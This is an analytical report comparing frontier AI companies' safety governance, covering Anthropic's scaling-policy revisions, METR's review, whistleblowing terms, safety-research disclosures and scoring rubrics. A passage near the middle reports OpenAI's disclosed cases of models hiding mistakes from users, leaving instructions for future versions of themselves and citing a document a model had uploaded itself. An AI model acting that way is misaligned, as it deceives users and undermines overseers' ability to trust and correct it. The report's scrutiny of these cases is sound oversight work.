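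The founders also vote in the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the board has a new safety and risk committee, made up of Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, on that committee.

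In theory, the trust could replace directors, who could replace the chief executive. That gives it a good deal of influence over who runs Anthropic, but replacing people is a slow way to stop one release. The safety and risk committee might act faster, but the Responsible Scaling Policy in force since July gives the committee no role. Readers may want to check whether the next version does.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the trust would prevail in a serious dispute and concludes that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. He also considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's planned membership partly supports this view, since its five independent trustees are meant to have expertise in fields such as national security, public policy and social enterprise as well as AI safety.

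### How outsiders learned that Anthropic had met a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how these decision rights have worked in practice.

In November 2026, METR published an outside review of the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on this threshold. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's report understated how much the company's progress was speeding up.

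METR could publish its main conclusions freely and state where Anthropic had removed something. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The concern about helping competitors go faster has some force, since a faster race is one of the dangers the threshold is meant to detect.

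*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two statements that Anthropic made a day apart. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, it told investors in an amendment to its prospectus that it had determined that the threshold had been met. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

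Someone who read only the system card would have got the opposite impression. When tracking thresholds at a listed company, it therefore helps to read its securities filings too. Companies can be legally liable for misleading investors, so they have a reason to be careful in those filings.

The determination's consequences under the policy depend on further judgements by Anthropic. A model that has crossed this threshold counts as "highly capable", the standard that triggers an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. It is unclear whether a finding about expected models makes any existing model highly capable. Anthropic's promise to delay development while it is clearly ahead might also apply, but OpenAI released new models eight days after Mythos 5.2, so evidence of such a lead would be hard to find.

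### Whistleblowing and non-disparagement terms

Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company follows its procedure. Laws often protect whistleblowers who report illegal conduct, but breaking a voluntary commitment may not be illegal. It therefore matters whether a company's own whistleblowing policy also covers reports of broken safety commitments.

Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name, and they can send the report to an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It must tell the board promptly about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. It "may" also tell the public,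 but it doesn't have to, so outsiders might not hear about even a serious breach.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, and its Preparedness Framework directs employees to it if they suspect a violation. Under Microsoft's framework, employees can raise concerns through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they choose and with protection from retaliation. xAI wrote in 2025 that its employees could report concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. This does not cover a skipped evaluation, for example. Google and Meta forbid retaliation in their general codes of conduct.

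Non-disparagement agreements, which stop people from criticising a former employer, can undermine all of this. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former staff from the terms. That July, McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements and said the company would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

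Anthropic has since committed in its policy not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage current or former employees, or job candidates, from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone offered an agreement with a non-disparagement clause may disclose that the clause exists. If such clauses were secret, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints.

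A written policy is weak evidence that people feel able to use it. Companies could publish how many reports they received each year and how many they confirmed, which would rarely identify anyone.

### Tracking one commitment through its versions

Changes to a framework are easiest to see if the reader follows one promise at a time:

1. Collect every dated version, with its footnotes and appendices.
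2. Copy out the promise, the condition that triggers it and any exceptions.
3. If a passage disappears, search the rest of the document for it, because the company may have moved it or turned it into a recommendation.
4. Only then read the company's own summary of changes, and note what it leaves out.

Anthropic makes changes to its commitments fairly easy to track. It lists the versions of its policy by date, along with some redlines, which are copies with the changes marked. Its August Risk Report also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Anthropic keeps an archive of goals that it has completed or substantially altered.

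The table tracks Anthropic's commitment to pause. The entries for 2023 and 2024 draw on an analysis by Williams and Freund, who trace the exceptions in a footnote.

| Version | What Anthropic undertook to do | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level | In an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent |
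| 2.0 (October 2024) | The same | If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The same | The same as in 2.0 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | In all other cases |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | The same, plus a statement that it may also pause in other cases | In all other cases, at its own discretion |

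Anthropic's commitment to pause changed little from 2023 to 2025, but the exception to it became broader. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in something close to a global emergency. Under version 2.0, it could do so if a competitor had weaker safeguards, although it said it would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Whether Anthropic would have to pause therefore came to depend partly on how the least careful frontier developer behaved.

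In its changelog, Anthropic describes eleven notable changes in version 2.0 but does not mention the wider exception, and it states that it kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. By July 2026, Anthropic had listed redlines for four of its seven revisions, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, the two that changed this commitment most. A redline for version 3.0 would have been hard to read because that version was a complete rewrite, but one for version 2.0 would have been useful.

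Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no equivalent sentence. Anthropic now promises to delay development only when it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or when they all have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

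Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's new policy as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not keep up. Now it starts with more modest safeguards and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches might lead to the same safeguards when every company behaves well. They differ most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the new policy requires strong evidence before Anthropic has to delay anything.

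Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy moved some safeguards from the company's own requirements to its recommendations for the whole industry. Under the earlier policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In version 3.0, a similar requirement appears only as an industry recommendation, and it applies at a higher level of capability. Security against theft by governments also became an industry recommendation. Both versions cover these topics, so someone searching by topic alone could conclude that nothing had changed.

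Under its new policy, Anthropic stopped promising to pause development of a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one, but it remained free to pause. Press reports simplified this change. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, for instance, reported that Anthropic would not stop development in that situation.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases its commitments do not cover. Anthropic describes the revision as mostly a clarification, which seems fair. The statement describes the company's intentions, but nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

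### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI, Google and Meta also take other developers into account, each in a different way.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It works much as Anthropic's did before 2026, but with stricter conditions. OpenAI must announce any change, so outsiders would know when it had used the clause, though they could not easily check its judgement of the overall risk.

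Google presented the safeguards in its February 2025 framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google also considers competitors' models and security in its ordinary assessments, so it has no single event to announce.

Meta's thresholds depend partly on what other developers' models can do. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it lists, if it could not reduce the risk. If a rival released a model that gave the same help to someone planning a biological attack, Meta's model would no longer be the only way to get that help, so it might fall below the threshold without any change to the model or its safeguards.

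Of the four companies, only Anthropic has a clause here that can strengthen safeguards. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, but does not promise to delay a model in the meantime. Williams and Freund would like other companies to copy this clause. It would help most if companies published enough about their safeguards for rivals to recognise a better one.

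All these clauses make it harder to hold a company to its commitments. To show that Anthropic should have paused under version 2.2, a critic had to show that a model lacked the required safeguards and that no competitor had triggered the exception. Under version 3.4, the critic must also know what Anthropic believed about its competitors' unreleased models.

### Two readings of the changes

Critics argue that companies loosen their commitments when those commitments start to constrain them, and the expert panel behind the AI Safety Index agrees. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. He credits the company for saying so openly and in advance. In a second post, he advises readers to treat version 3.0 as a plan rather than a set of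 commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He thinks the most important parts are the regular Risk Reports, the safety roadmap and the points at which executives, the board or the trust can block a major advance.

The timing of several changes supports the critics. Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude more kinds of insider on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It revised its threshold for novel biological weapons in May 2026. In July it revised its threshold for automated research, four months before announcing that it had met that threshold.

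Anthropic gives two main reasons for the rewrite. The first is that a company acting alone can make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

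The second is that the early thresholds did not work as intended. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had learned a lot about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the company believes its policy led to stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But the policy did not produce agreement on how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology. Anthropic also admits that its threshold for automated research has been hard to define in measurable terms.

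Williams and Freund also report the argument that a policy with milder consequences may produce more honest assessments. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, so it had a reason not to declare it. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met the threshold fits this argument. It fits the critics' reading equally well, because by then the announcement no longer obliged the company to stop.

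The dates alone cannot settle the matter. A company that wanted to escape its commitments would change a threshold as its models approached it. So would a company that discovered, on trying to apply the threshold, that it was badly written. It is more useful to look at whether all the changes go in the company's favour, and in Anthropic's case they do not. A comparison of versions 3.0 and 3.4 turns up changes in both directions:

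- Anthropic used to consult the trust on the choice of outside reviewers. It now needs the trust's approval, and the trust can demand an outside review itself.
- Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report.
- Separate internal reviewers used to criticise each draft report. Anthropic now promises only to seek comprehensive internal feedback.
- All staff with regular clearance used to see the full report. Anthropic now promises this to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions.

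Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, partly because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a commitment it would not follow. They also note that many people had understood the old commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They add that the company should push harder for regulation if it believes that only collective action can solve the problem.

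Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was not good enough. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

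Anthropic's announcement that it would pause the release of its next AI model is evidence against the view that it will never slow down on its own. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Amodei called the delays costly, but the share price rose by almost 16 per cent that day. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community.

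But Anthropic chose when the delay would start and will judge when it can end. Amodei also called for the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This resembles the commitment Anthropic made for itself in 2023, and it fits the company's argument that such a rule works only if it applies to everyone. The 14-day wait is the easiest part of the announcement to track because its length is specified. Anthropic announced it in an essay by its chief executive, so the next version of the policy will show whether the company is willing to make it a rule.

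## Comparing reported safety research

When Anthropic delayed its next training run in November 2026, it tied the length of the delay to progress on safety. Outsiders would struggle to judge that progress because frontier developers describe their safety research mostly by naming topics and partners. Safety research here means work on methods for making AI systems safer or understanding their risks. It excludes testing a particular model before release, though companies often report the two together.

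### What the codes ask for

Under the eighth action of the Hiroshima code, developers should prioritise research that reduces societal, safety and security risks, and invest in effective safeguards. The White House commitments also include research on societal risks. Neither text sets a minimum, so a company that funds two doctoral students and a company with a large laboratory can both say they comply.

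In the research theme of its questionnaire, the OECD asks:

- how the company advances research and investment in areas such as security, fairness, robustness and interpretability (explaining how a model arrives at its outputs);
- how it supports research on labelling and tracing AI-generated content;
- whether it takes part in joint projects and investments on AI safety, including tools for evaluating and reducing risk;
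- what research it pursues to reduce socio-economic and environmental risks.

The OECD does not ask for a budget or the number of researchers, so a company can answer all four questions in full without giving either.

The OECD concluded from the first round of reports that investment in AI safety is growing. A single round can show growth only if companies include figures for earlier years, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave no yearly spending figures in their answers about research.

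Amazon has not yet reported under version 2.0 of the questionnaire, so a comparison that includes Amazon has to use the 2025 answers.

### What the companies answered

The table shows what three of the five companies wrote in 2025, mainly under the research theme, with a few details from other parts of the reports.

| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research areas | Fairness, alignment, security, frontier risks | New capabilities such as agents, emerging risks, misuse | Robustness, interpretability, bias, misuse |
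| Support for outside research | $20m fairness programme with the US National Science Foundation; £5m for alignment research; $5m in computing credits; about $1m in fairness awards | A joint fund that started with $10m; academic awards | Grants and fellowships, with no sums |
| Tools for others | None named | SynthID Text, a watermarking tool; ShieldGemma, a set of content filters | Moderation tools |
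| Papers | 283, from academics in the fairness programme | More than 300 on "responsible AI" | Links to individual papers, no total |
| Own safety budget, staff or computing power | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Amazon gives by far the most figures, nearly all for money going to people outside the company. The £5 million goes to an international project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, on making AI systems behave predictably and in line with human values. The $5 million in credits went to a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute to develop ways to test models. The largest item is a three-year, $20 million programme, but Amazon funded it jointly and does not state its own share or when the programme began. Amazon also describes this programme in answers to two different questions, so it is easy to count twice when adding up the sums.

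OpenAI names more technical topics than Amazon does and links to some of the papers, including two on explaining what happens inside a language model. But its answer on joint safety projects only refers the reader to its answer on content labelling, which describes image metadata, watermarks and a $2 million fund that OpenAI set up with Microsoft for AI education. The relevant collaborations, such as tests by the research groups METR and Apollo and agreements with the US and British institutes, appear under the risk theme. The reference looks like a clerical error, but a coder who read only the answer it points to would conclude that OpenAI had almost no research partners.

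Anthropic answers all four questions with links. On the main question about research, it lists five sections of its Transparency Hub. Going by their titles, two cover identifying and assessing risks, one covers technical standards, one covers public reports, and only "Public Benefit Research and Support" is clearly about research. The form therefore contains almost no information about what Anthropic studies. Yet technical research was one reason reviewers gave for placing Anthropic first in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a ranking by a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology.

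Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes work with government AI institutes in the US and elsewhere, contributions to the safety benchmarks of MLCommons, an engineering consortium, and an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft also works with the Appia Foundation and OpenTelemetry, among other groups, on cyber benchmarks, AI assurance and ways of observing what systems do. Microsoft also complained that the sector lacks consistent measurement, which makes progress hard to assess, a complaint that also applies to what companies report about research.

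### Joint projects and the Frontier Model Forum

The companies report many of the same collaborations. Amazon, Google and OpenAI each mention their seat on the steering committee of C2PA, the group behind the metadata standard for AI-generated images. Google reports that all five companies are founding members of the Coalition for Secure AI, which it launched with partners in 2024 to invest in security research and build open-source tools. Membership therefore does little to distinguish the five, and what each company contributed, such as code, data or staff time, is more informative.

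The Frontier Model Forum is the collaboration closest to frontier safety research. Google reports that it co-founded the AI Safety Fund with other members of the forum. The fund gives grants to independent researchers for work on evaluating and red-teaming frontier models. The forum announced the fund in October 2023 and named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists as contributors. Google does not report how much of the first $10 million it contributed. If every contributor reported the full amount, adding up their reports would count the same money several times.

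The fund has an advantage over research inside the companies because grant recipients work elsewhere and can publish unwelcome results. How independent they are in practice depends on who chooses the projects and whether the researchers get access to unreleased models.

### What the answers leave out

Some of these companies give precise figures on subjects other than safety. Google reports $120 million for AI education and training, and a $25 million call for projects that use AI for the UN's development goals. Both are larger than the only sum it reports for safety research, a sum it shares with others. A company that publishes its education budget could presumably publish a safety research budget too, though it might find it harder to decide what to count.

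Developers rarely give evidence that their research changed a product. Google does so for SynthID Text, a watermark it developed in-house and uses in the Gemini app. It also released the code, so outsiders can examine the method as well as see where Google applies it. OpenAI writes that its findings on bias inform model development and moderation, but in its answers on research it does not name a finding and the change that followed.

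Amazon gives its most specific example in its answer on environmental risks. New liquid cooling cuts the energy its data centres use for mechanical cooling by up to 46 per cent at peak times, and its centres score 1.15 on a standard measure of energy overhead, against an industry average of 1.25. An equally specific answer on safety might include a training method, the failure it was meant to reduce, and how often that failure occurred before and after.

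### Counting papers, staff and computing power

Without figures from the companies, outsiders can try to measure research effort themselves. The easiest way to start is to count papers, because they are public, but raw counts can mislead. Amazon's 283 publications and Google's 300 are similar totals for almost entirely different things. Amazon's figure covers work on fairness by 70 academics at more than 40 institutions, partly funded by the US government. Google's covers its own output on "responsible AI", a label that includes topics from cyberattacks to health equity, over a period it does not specify.

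Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, applied one definition of safety research to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They collected papers that the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, kept the 80 on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and sorted these into nine approaches. They found few or no papers on three topics: risks from several AI systems interacting, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the problem, and designs that are safe from the start. They also doubted that companies' incentives to work on these topics would grow much over time.

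Their count is out of date because it ends before the release of any model that companies sell today. Researchers can still repeat the method, but they have to fix the period, the definition of safety and a rule for papers with authors from several institutions, and should have a second person sort a sample of the papers. Even a careful count gives a short note the same weight as two years of work. It also misses research that a company keeps private, sometimes for good reasons, as with methods for getting past a safeguard. A count of papers would also leave out some findings that OpenAI publishes in system cards and updates to its usage policies.

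A staff count would include people whose work never appears in public. Outsiders can estimate it from author lists and professional profiles, but the result depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. An engineer who tunes a filter for abusive messages and a scientist who studies whether models deceive their developers might both belong to a "safety" team. Many people also split their time between safety and other work, and their profiles rarely show how. Amazon reports 65 doctoral fellowships from its university programme, but does not state how many concern safety, and the fellows are not Amazon staff.

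Computing power matters because experiments on large models need a lot of it, and safety researchers compete for it with product teams. The share of computing power given to safety research also shows a company's priorities better than the amount of money spent on it, since other teams cannot use the same chips at the same time. But some valuable work, such as analysing how an attacker might combine several tools, needs very little computing power. Readers also cannot interpret the share unless the company explains what total it is based on.

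### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years.

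OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured "to date", which fixed the amount at the level of July 2023. If its capacity later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 per cent of the new total. Many people who repeated the pledge left out "to date" and took it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's capacity, including any added later.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent. One of them said OpenAI had not explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little until the fourth year.

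In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This version is more generous because it is not tied to 2023 capacity, but it is also much looser because testing before a release and screening user inputs both count as safety efforts. A company with many users would have to do a good deal of both even if it had no interest in controlling superhuman AI.

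OpenAI filed its first HAIP report eight months later. In its research answers, it wrote that it invests "heavily" in internal safety research, and mentioned neither version of the pledge.

If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI failed to keep the original promise while the team existed. Outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the later one without knowing which activities it counts. OpenAI could settle the question by listing those activities and publishing the percentage of its computing power they use each year, without revealing the total.

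OpenAI's monitoring of its agents happens to use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models, but that computing power goes to ongoing supervision and does not fulfil the research pledge.

### Research claims that outsiders can check

A claim about research is checkable if someone outside the company could find out that it is false. "We invest heavily in safety" is not checkable, because no result would contradict it. Microsoft's claim about its alliance is partly checkable. A journalist could ask for the names of the 18 universities and call them to confirm that the alliance exists, but would need the universities' own publications to confirm that it found anything.

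OpenAI came closer in September 2026, when it released a framework for tracking and disclosing cases of misaligned behaviour, along with six reports. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) describes models that hid mistakes from users and left instructions for future versions of themselves. OpenAI warned that the reports cover individual cases, do not show how often such behaviour occurs, and are not a complete account.

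*OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (The Standard, 2026) describes a case from May in which a model answered a question by citing a document it had put on the internet itself. An incident like this can leave traces outside the company, such as the file and its upload date. Another case involved an unreleased model during training. Nobody outside OpenAI can run that model, so readers must trust the transcript or wait for someone to reproduce the behaviour in a model outsiders can use.

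Readers can check Anthropic's result against its goal for finding jailbreaks internally. Anthropic published the goal months before the result, so it could not quietly choose an easier target afterwards. If it also published the comparison data, with the dangerous prompts removed, others could repeat the calculation.

### The objection that safety research serves the companies

Some critics doubt that more safety research, even if measured properly, would reduce risk. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's training. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it, and it later made ChatGPT useful enough to attract a mass market. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in one sense, but it also makes the model more profitable and may speed up the race between developers that worries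 the critics.

Anthropic replies in its HAIP report that it builds frontier models "in order to conduct empirical safety research" as well as to deploy useful products. Its argument is that researchers need the most capable models to study their dangers. This is partly convincing, because deception by an agent that works alone for hours is hard to investigate in a system too weak to work that long. But the argument justifies only access to frontier models, which a company could also give to outside researchers. It also doesn't show how much of the company's effort goes into safety research, so readers still need the missing figures.

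Some safety research also improves capabilities, which is a reason to compare the topics developers study as well as the number of papers they publish. A company would have commercial reasons to work on robustness and instruction-following even if it were unconcerned about catastrophic risk. It has much less to gain commercially from studying how several AI systems might collude, a topic close to one of the research gaps that Delaney, Guest and Williams identified. Work on such topics is therefore better evidence of concern about safety than research on making chatbots more dependable.

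Publicity is harder to separate out, because even an embarrassing disclosure can improve a company's reputation for honesty. OpenAI published its six cases after months of criticism over incidents, some of which it had acknowledged only after others reported them. It also wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". That statement may well have been good public relations, but it is also an admission about the state of the research that customers and investors could hold against the company. OpenAI made no comparable admission in its research answers to the OECD.

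## Scoring and ranking companies

Comparing companies theme by theme produces a lot of detail but no overall ranking. Researchers who want one use a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with scoring rules, to turn company documents into comparable scores. Scores make it easy to see which companies are ahead and which have improved, but they depend on many small decisions by the rubric's designers, and some of those decisions can change the ranking.

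Three exercises score frontier developers in some depth. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their commitments to the White House. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores 12 safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on a much wider range of conduct, from model testing to lobbying.

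| | White House study | Framework evaluation | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2025 | December 2025, later revised | July 2026 |
| Criteria | 30, each scored 0 or 1 | 65, each scored from 0 to 100% | 37, in six graded domains |
| Evidence | What the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024 | The framework alone | Company documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey, up to 3 June 2026 |
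| Scorers | Two, working separately | One per criterion, with two more checking | Seven outside experts, not all of whom graded every domain |
| Weights | Every indicator counts the same | Set by the researchers, with four equal dimensions | Left to each expert within a domain, with six equal domains |
| Silence | Scores 0 | Scores 0 | Left to each expert |

### How documents become scores

Scorers begin by breaking a broad promise into questions that two people could answer the same way. Wang and colleagues took their 30 indicators word for word from the White House text. For example, the commitment to research societal risks became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. These were still too vague to score, so the researchers wrote a test for each. A company gets the point for its trust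 and safety team if it names one and its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

The scorers also have to decide which evidence counts. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. This is fair in that each company controls its own score, but it means that bad news doesn't lower a company's score. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

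SaferAI's researchers left out system cards and research papers because these may describe something a company did only once, and to avoid favouring large companies that publish a lot. A company therefore gets credit only for what it has committed to in its framework, not for good practices it describes elsewhere.

Having two people score separately shows how much the scores depend on interpretation. The two scorers in the White House study initially agreed on 75.6 per cent of 480 decisions. They blamed the vague wording of the commitments for much of the disagreement. Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute gives a comparable figure.

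Adding up points gives each topic a weight, even if nobody chooses the weights deliberately. The White House study counts every indicator equally, but it has seven indicators on public reporting and only two on rewards for outsiders who find vulnerabilities, so public reporting has three and a half times as much influence on the total. Averaging the scores for the eight commitments instead would give companies different overall scores from the same evidence.

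### What silence does to a score

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria. A company's documents show that it meets six and fails one, and they contain nothing about the other three. Its score depends on what the scorers do with those three:

| Treatment of silence | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Left out | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Counts as success | 9 of 10 | 90% |

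The true figure for all ten practices lies between 60 and 90 per cent. The width of that range always equals the share of criteria on which the company reports nothing, here three out of ten.

Leaving out the criteria that the company didn't address amounts to assuming that it meets them at the same rate as the ones it wrote about. That is probably too generous, since companies have more reason to publish good news than bad. It also rewards companies for hiding failures. If the company deleted the sentence that revealed its one failure, its score would rise from 86 to 100 per cent. Under the stricter rule, which counts unaddressed criteria as unmet, its score would stay at 60 per cent.

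Counting silence as failure gives companies a better incentive to disclose, but it can make a company that discloses little look careless. Suppose a second company discloses everything and meets seven of the ten criteria, for a score of 70%. The first company scores 60% if silence counts as failure and 86% if silence is left out. Since 70% lies within the first company's range, the evidence does not show which of the two has better practices. The same evidence would place the first company above a third that disclosed everything and met only five criteria.

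Scorers could avoid much of this problem by publishing the range, or at least by marking nondisclosure and failure differently. Wang and colleagues give 0 for both, so their scores are best read as minimums. They point out that of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may have kept the other seven without telling the public.

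### The White House commitments

The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13.3 per cent. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off for evidence, while the others had signed more than a year before it.

Wang and colleagues found the weakest results on model weight security. The average score was 17 per cent, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, and none met all three indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, meeting two each. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats.

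Despite these results, the 11 companies may still protect their weights. Companies have better reasons to stay silent about security than about most other subjects, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without making theft easier.

Companies did best on watermarking and tracing AI-generated content, with an average of 92.2 per cent, but many got full marks because they don't make audio or image models. Such a company receives four of the 30 points (13 per cent) without doing anything. A separate mark for "not applicable" would have prevented this.

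The six companies that were then members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) received the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. Part of this gap comes from the indicator for exchanging information about risks, which the scorers awarded largely on the basis of membership. As one of 30 indicators, it accounts for at most 3.3 percentage points of a gap of about 34.

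It is harder to tell whether forum membership raised companies' scores. All six members had also signed the commitments in the first group, in July 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this group's practices already matched the commitments more closely. Inflection, the only company in the first group outside the forum, scored 36.7 per cent. That is consistent with an effect of membership, but Inflection is only one company and is much smaller than the members. Large companies have more staff to write the documents that earn points.

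Anyone who reuses these figures should recalculate them. The paper's abstract gives 17 per cent for weight security, but its results section gives 22.9 per cent. The paper's scores for individual companies add up to 8 of 48 possible points, which is 17 per cent. The results section also lists Adobe at 36.7 per cent, but the paper's averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50 per cent.

### Safety frameworks

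SaferAI's researchers took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it does not mention, 10 per cent if it barely acknowledges the subject, 50 per cent if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 per cent if its coverage is exemplary. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

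Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 with 24, Meta with 21, Google DeepMind with 20, and Microsoft and Amazon with 18 each. xAI and Nvidia scored 16 each, and Cohere was last with 8. The median was 18 per cent.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
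| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls this the "peer ceiling" and puts it at 54 per cent overall. The figure is useful for answering companies that call the criteria unrealistic, because every point in it comes from something a competitor has already written. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow most from other industries.

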